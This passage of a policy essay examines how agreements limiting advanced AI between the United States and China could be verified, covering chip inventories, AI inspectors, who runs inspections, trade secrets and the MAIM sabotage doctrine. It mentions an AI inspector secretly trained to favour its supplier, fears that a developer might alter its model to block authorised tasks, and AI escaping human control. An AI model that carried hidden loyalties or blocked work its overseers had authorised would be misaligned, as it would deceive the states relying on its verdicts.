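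The department said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal, but would not let a supplier restrict lawful operations. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the law had not kept up with AI. Agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. If he is right about the law, an agency could carry out a great deal of surveillance while keeping a promise to act lawfully.

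The courts have not settled the matter. In the summer, a federal judge in California found that the department had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority held that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the department considered authorised. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering further review.

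By the same reasoning, an agency could see a limit built into a surveillance machine to protect the public as a defect, or even sabotage, and switch to a supplier that does not insist on it. A contract is therefore a weak way to impose such a limit. Anthropic's terms also protected only Americans, but most of the people whose calls an American system searched under a treaty would be foreigners.

### How much intrusion each method needs

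The methods of looking for a secret project differ enormously in how many people they affect:

| Method | What it collects | Whom it affects | What it might find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Owners and locations of chips | Chip makers, dealers and data-centre operators | Missing chips, but not those hidden before the first count |
| Satellite images | Buildings and cooling equipment | Almost nobody | Sites with about 10,000 H100s or more |
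| Electricity, trade and bank records | Companies' power use and purchases | Businesses and some of their customers | Unusual loads or payments |
| Interviews | Accounts of people's work | About 500 leading researchers | Inconsistent stories and unlisted computers |
| AI inspector | Code, logs and work messages | Staff at the site | Forbidden work at known sites |
| Bulk interception | Calls and messages | Whole populations | Careless projects with many staff |
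| Freedom tags | Everything the wearer sees and hears | Everyone | Almost any project whose staff have to wear the tags |

Interviewing 500 researchers affects only people who might know something, whereas intercepting a billion people's calls to find a project with 500 staff would affect two million people for every staff member. More intrusion also doesn't always improve verification. A government that ran a system of freedom tags could exempt the staff of its own secret project from wearing them, and its rival would then learn nothing about the project from the surveillance of everyone else.

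Under the principle of proportionality in human rights law, governments must consider whether a less intrusive method would work. As long as forbidden projects need 10,000 chips, chip inventories and satellites would often be enough to detect them, and governments could limit wiretaps to people already suspected on other evidence. If the necessary number falls to a few hundred, satellites will find little, and governments without a nearly complete chip inventory will be more tempted to monitor everyone's communications. States that put off counting chips to protect commercial secrets may therefore later have to choose between giving up on verification and giving up far more of their citizens' privacy.

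## Who would run the system, and why states might accept it

Whoever operates a chip inventory or an AI inspector decides where to look and sees the results first. Two rivals could inspect each other, give the job to an international body, or have a third country host the checks. Their choice affects who might learn a state's secrets and where that state can appeal if accused of cheating.

### Three arrangements and their record

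When only two states sign an arms control agreement, they nearly always inspect each other. Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre has a database of 99 provisions for checking compliance, taken from just over 30 agreements signed between 1959 and 2015. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, found that the parties do their own inspecting under 58 of the 61 provisions in two-party agreements. In agreements with more members, they do so under only about 20 of 38, and an international body inspects under the rest. The number of members explains much of this difference. Two states need only two inspection teams, but if each of 50 states sent a team to every other, they would need 2,450.

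While thirty Americans watched the gate of the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, Soviet inspectors watched a factory in Utah, so either government could answer obstruction at one site with obstruction at the other. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague cannot retaliate in this way, but its roughly 100 inspectors work for all 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention rather than for a rival. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, argue that this makes their findings harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

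International bodies also operate most of the treaty provisions for challenge inspections, which deal with suspected violations. They operate nine of the 13 that Chennery and colleagues counted. Challenge inspections therefore account for nine of the about 21 provisions that international bodies operate, compared with four of the 78 that states operate themselves. The count covers what treaties allow, not how often anyone used these powers or caught a violator.

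An international body would probably have more use for AI than states that inspect each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that international bodies use remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as such states do. They propose a worldwide network that would collect data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing, with visits to sites where something looked wrong. People could not read all that data, and expert staff would be hard to hire. Inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

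The body would also depend on its members for intelligence, since it would have no spies of its own, and a member could use the inspections for its own spying. In the 1990s, American intelligence used United Nations inspections in Iraq to intercept Iraqi military communications. Newspapers revealed this in 1999, and the Security Council replaced the discredited inspectorate later that year.

A third country might have less reason to spy. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, published in September 2026, proposes Australia, which has no leading AI company to favour and no advanced project that could use a rival's secrets. Australia already hosts 21 stations that monitor for nuclear tests, and in 1996 it broke a deadlock over the nuclear test ban treaty by taking the text directly to the UN General Assembly. But Australia is an American ally, and the article concedes that China and the United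 States would be unlikely to trust it equally. It therefore recommends that Australia contribute to a multilateral body.

Even a neutral host might not be independent. Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland, sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments. From 1970, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned the company and could read many of its customers' messages.

| Arrangement | Who would choose the AI | Main advantage | Main weakness |
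|---|---|---|---|
| Each state inspects the other | The two states, separately or together | Either can retaliate against obstruction | Other countries have no say |
| International body | Its staff, under a council of members | Its findings look less partisan | It relies on members for intelligence |
| Third country hosts the checks | The host, with both rivals' consent | It has no leading AI company to favour | One rival may influence or infiltrate it |

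States could combine these arrangements. The United States and China might inspect each other's largest data centres while an international body inspects the rest of the world, though other governments would notice that the two leading countries had exempted themselves from outside inspection.

### Who can inspect and who can object

Participants in an AI safety hackathon used the same database to examine 128 arms control agreements. They coded each agreement for the authority to inspect, the burden of reporting and complying, and the power to contest a finding. Authority and burden rose almost together, but the power to contest did not keep pace with either. Agreements with many members offered more consultation than two-party agreements but gave weaker powers to inspect.

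This coding shows whether a clause exists, but not whom it affects. It makes the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty look mild, although the treaty places the burden of inspection on states without nuclear weapons and leaves the arsenals of the five recognised nuclear powers alone. *Local detours on a narrow path* describes the IAEA's inspections in China as a possible precedent for AI. The precedent is limited because China, as a recognised nuclear power, chooses which civilian facilities to offer for inspection.

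An AI treaty could be just as unequal. A country with no leading AI company would have to declare its chips, admit inspectors and give up the chance to build its own advanced models. If American or Chinese software flagged one of its data centres, the country might have nobody able to dispute the result. A right of appeal would be of little use unless the country could see the data, examine the model and repeat the analysis on computers it trusted.

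India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it called discriminatory, and built nuclear weapons. One of the hackathon's participants argues that leaving an AI treaty would make a country less safe, since no country can protect itself from a dangerous AI by building another. That is a good reason for smaller states to want a treaty, but a weaker reason to accept one that gives them no power over the inspectors, especially if they doubt that AI is so dangerous.

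### The leader's inspector

The state leading in AI can supply the most capable AI inspector. It can also learn the most from access to a rival's sites, because its models are better at finding weaknesses in code and drawing conclusions from small details. The state that is behind therefore has the most reason to refuse the inspector, and is least able to check whether it was secretly trained to favor its supplier.

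The leader also has secrets to protect, because a follower that saw the leader's training code could copy years of research. So the leader may prefer an AI that reveals only a verdict, while the follower may prefer people or simple devices that it understands.

Suppose the agreement would be worth 10 points to each state if the leader's best model did the inspecting, but only 7 if an older model did, because the older one would miss more violations. Each state subtracts what it expects to lose through exposed secrets. With invented numbers, the results might be:

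| Inspector | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's best model | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 12 = −2 |
| Older model that both have examined | 7 − 3 = 4 | 7 − 5 = 2 |

The follower rejects the better inspector, but both states gain from using the worse one. The leader could instead offer the follower something worth 3 points, perhaps chips or published research, to accept its best model. That would leave the leader with 5 points and the follower with 1. But states probably wouldn't trade away some secrets, such as the location of their nuclear missiles, whatever they were offered.

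The type of limit also affects who gains. A freeze at everyone's current level preserves the leader's advantage, while a ceiling above the follower's current level gives the follower time to catch up. MIRI acknowledges in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that its proposal would give up America's technological lead.

In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo compares accepting limits on AI to the nuclear powers' decision to restrain themselves in order to get a non-proliferation deal. He thinks a leader has more reason to hold back this time, because an advanced AI could turn on its makers or help a president become a dictator. He also thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He believes Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so an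 American slowdown would slow China too.

This argument persuades only leaders who share his fears. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). A president who believes that has little reason to give up a lead in AI in exchange for inspections.

### Companies and their trade secrets

Governments own nuclear weapons, but private companies own most of the leading AI models and the chips that run them. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on MIRI's draft treaty, Scher (2025) describes this as one of the main differences from nuclear arms control. Another is the money involved. Scher contrasts the market for ozone-damaging chemicals, about $10 billion when governments restricted them, with Nvidia's value of $4 trillion. The comparison exaggerates the gap because it sets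 sales against a company's market value, but AI companies clearly have far more to lose.

A company may fear its domestic competitors as much as foreign spies. If the inspector were an OpenAI model, Anthropic would have to let a competitor's system read its code. Limiting what the inspector could report would reduce the risk, and so would using a model that no single company controlled. Companies already let some outsiders see confidential information. Financial auditors study their accounts and publish only conclusions, and chemical companies accept OPCW inspections under rules that protect business information.

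The AI Futures Project's plan would instead get rid of many of the secrets by making companies publish how they train their models and what their research computers are doing, while keeping customers' conversations private. Companies that are behind would benefit, and those ahead would lose much of their advantage. The equipment would be cheap by comparison, at perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the interview, or $10 million to $100 million for one that costs $10 billion.

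### Where governments stand

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI but have not agreed to any verification. After the May 2026 summit in Beijing, China announced the talks as a formal result, but Washington had issued no matching statement when the Asia Society published *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Both governments confirmed the talks in September. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the aim as more transparency between the two leading AI powers, while China mentioned preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control. In November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Bessent had announced the start of the dialogue.

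Lonergan notes that these arrangements have no means of verification or enforcement. She compares them to Cold War confidence-building measures, which were voluntary steps to prevent misunderstandings. The arrangements would not reveal a secret project, but officials who know each other through them might find it easier to discuss a suspicious building.

American leaders have shown more interest in using AI to verify the Biological Weapons Convention than to verify limits on AI. In September 2025, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The next day, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI. Washington might therefore find an AI inspector more appealing than the international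 body that would normally run it.

China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and wants it to lead international work on AI. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) finds that the United States and China disagree about the role of the UN and similar bodies. Even if both wanted verification, they would have to settle that dispute or inspect each other directly. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that companies' reports about themselves cannot replace outside checks.

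### Proposals and objections

The newest proposal for the United States and China is Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November. It first turns broad goals into specific, checkable claims, then discusses how to check them through oversight, proof and infrastructure. Shih and colleagues present these approaches as complementary and want the two countries to develop methods that both trust. They warn that the methods differ in maturity and need more testing and discussion with public authorities and industry.

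MIRI's plan covers the whole world, so it relies on a new international body modelled on the IAEA. According to Scher, the body would monitor chips, receive intelligence from members about possible secret projects and carry out challenge inspections. The methods Scher describes for checking what the chips are doing, such as rerunning some of their computations elsewhere, do not need an AI to make a judgement. But Scher calls the ban on AI research one of the plan's weak points because it is hard to verify. An AI inspector could help verify it.

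The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) describes a US-Chinese deal to delay superintelligence. Each government would regulate its own companies, with no single global regulator, and every other party could check the results. If research were published, an AI inspector would have fewer secrets to protect, though military work would remain sensitive. The group also wants engineers to build auditing tools that preserve privacy, which could include such an inspector. It estimates a 5% to 20% chance that governments will adopt something like its plan.

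Kokotajlo expects the deal to work more like the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union than like a signed treaty. Hundreds of officials would be in constant contact, even while their governments spied on each other. Working this way could help the governments handle problems that nobody foresaw when writing the rules, but it would also make the deal depend heavily on good relations between them.

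Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that any such system would still require states to trust one another's declarations, the monitoring equipment, the standards of evidence and whoever settles disputes. Verification can detect a breach, but it gives states no reason to stay in the agreement once technology or the balance of power has changed.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject any agreement to limit AI. They expect China to sign one and cheat, while courts hold American companies to the rules. They also think China wants limits because it is behind and would gain from slowing everyone else. They call meaningful verification almost impossible, since a model can switch from legal work to hacking without any visible change. They say Claude 4.7 largely wrote the section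 that makes this argument. Instead of an agreement, they would deny China advanced chips and manufacturing equipment.

The export controls that Dodge and Hochberg propose depend on knowing where chips and chip-making machines go. A treaty body could use the same information to count them, which undermines part of their objection. They are right that smuggling weakens export controls, but it would weaken a treaty for the same reason. Their historical argument is stronger. After the First World War, other governments knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the political will to stop it, and better detection would not have changed that.

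### From an alert to a penalty

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Under the nuclear test ban treaty, which is not yet in force, an inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of 51 council members approve it, so a suspected state has to win over far fewer governments to prevent one than under the chemical weapons treaty.

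Under the chemical weapons rules, the host has up to 108 hours after inspectors enter the country to let them into the site. It may cover equipment and log off computers to protect unrelated secrets. These rules would work badly for AI. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes, so the host could copy it to a single hard drive and erase the original long before the inspectors got in. Removing 10,000 chips unnoticed would be much harder. Logging off the computers would also hide what the inspectors had come to see, but a host might leave them logged on if the inspector were an AI that could report only a verdict.

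In the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no state demanded a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that states tend not to use this power when a great power protects the suspect. They suggest that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to risk its trade or alliances by making an accusation. This could be one of AI's most useful roles. But states would then argue over who decides what triggers an inspection, and frequent false alarms would soon make them want to switch the system off.

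Before anyone imposes a penalty, the accused state needs a chance to answer. It might show a joint panel that the extra computing was a weather forecast, or ask for the same records to be analysed with a different model. The treaty would have to set a deadline, because talks between rivals can last for years. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk. The Soviet Union claimed it was for tracking objects in space, and didn't admit until 1989 that the radar violated the 1972 treaty on missile defences. That delay did limited harm because the radar never entered service, but a secret training run could be over in six months.

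Inspectors can also do their job and still fail to stop a violation. In 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two undeclared sites in North Korea, which refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA referred the case to the Security Council, but North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. An AI treaty could not rely on the Council to punish the United States or China, because each can veto its decisions.

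Scher discusses penalties ranging from sanctions to the destruction of infrastructure. In an agreement between two equals, the simplest penalty is for the other state to stop complying too. The AI Futures Project worries that both would then race with far more chips than they had when they signed. It therefore wants any data centres built after the deal to be destroyed if the deal collapses, which it calls "mutually assured compute destruction". The threat might discourage cheating, but each government would have to agree in advance to lose some of its most valuable property if the deal failed.

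### Watching without consent

States might also restrain each other without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. Each state spies on its rivals' projects and threatens to disable any that might give a rival permanent dominance or escape human control.

A state might escalate in steps, first reading developers' messages and then secretly corrupting a training run so that the model performed badly. If that failed, it could openly launch a cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally use missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI powers already face this threat from one another, because data centres are easy to sabotage and hard to protect. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an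 ordinary one.

Under MAIM, states would not have to negotiate over who inspects whom, but they would still have to find secret projects before they could sabotage them, and they might attack the wrong sites. In the earlier example, about 2% of satellite alerts were right. If a state attacked on evidence that weak, about 49 of every 50 attacks would hit buildings with no secret project.

Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want inspections too, and expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand them. This threat changes the bargaining between leader and follower. A follower that refuses inspections might be sabotaged instead. The leader's enormous data centres are the easiest targets, so it has a reason to prove that it isn't using them for anything threatening.

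They also propose inspectors similar to Shulman's. An AI would examine code and commands at the site and might report only whether the facility was creating a new destabilising model. They call such inspectors "speculative but increasingly plausible" and think the inspectors could help in the far future, when AI development may need less computing power and fewer large sites. If a conflict broke out, the inspectors' findings might help to confine it to AI projects.

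Secret sabotage could make the rivalry harder to control. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable, which helps to hide an attack. But the same unpredictability could lead a state to blame its rival for an ordinary fault. When Meta was training Llama 3, unexpected interruptions came about every three hours over one 54-day period, and a nervous government might have blamed any of them on sabotage. Sabotage also fails as a warning if the target doesn't realise it has been attacked.

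Open attacks may drive a project into hiding. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq greatly expanded its nuclear weapons work and moved it to secret sites, most of which inspectors found only after the 1991 Gulf War. A government that expected missiles to hit its largest data centre would have a similar reason to spread its chips among small, unmarked buildings, where satellites and saboteurs would struggle to find them.
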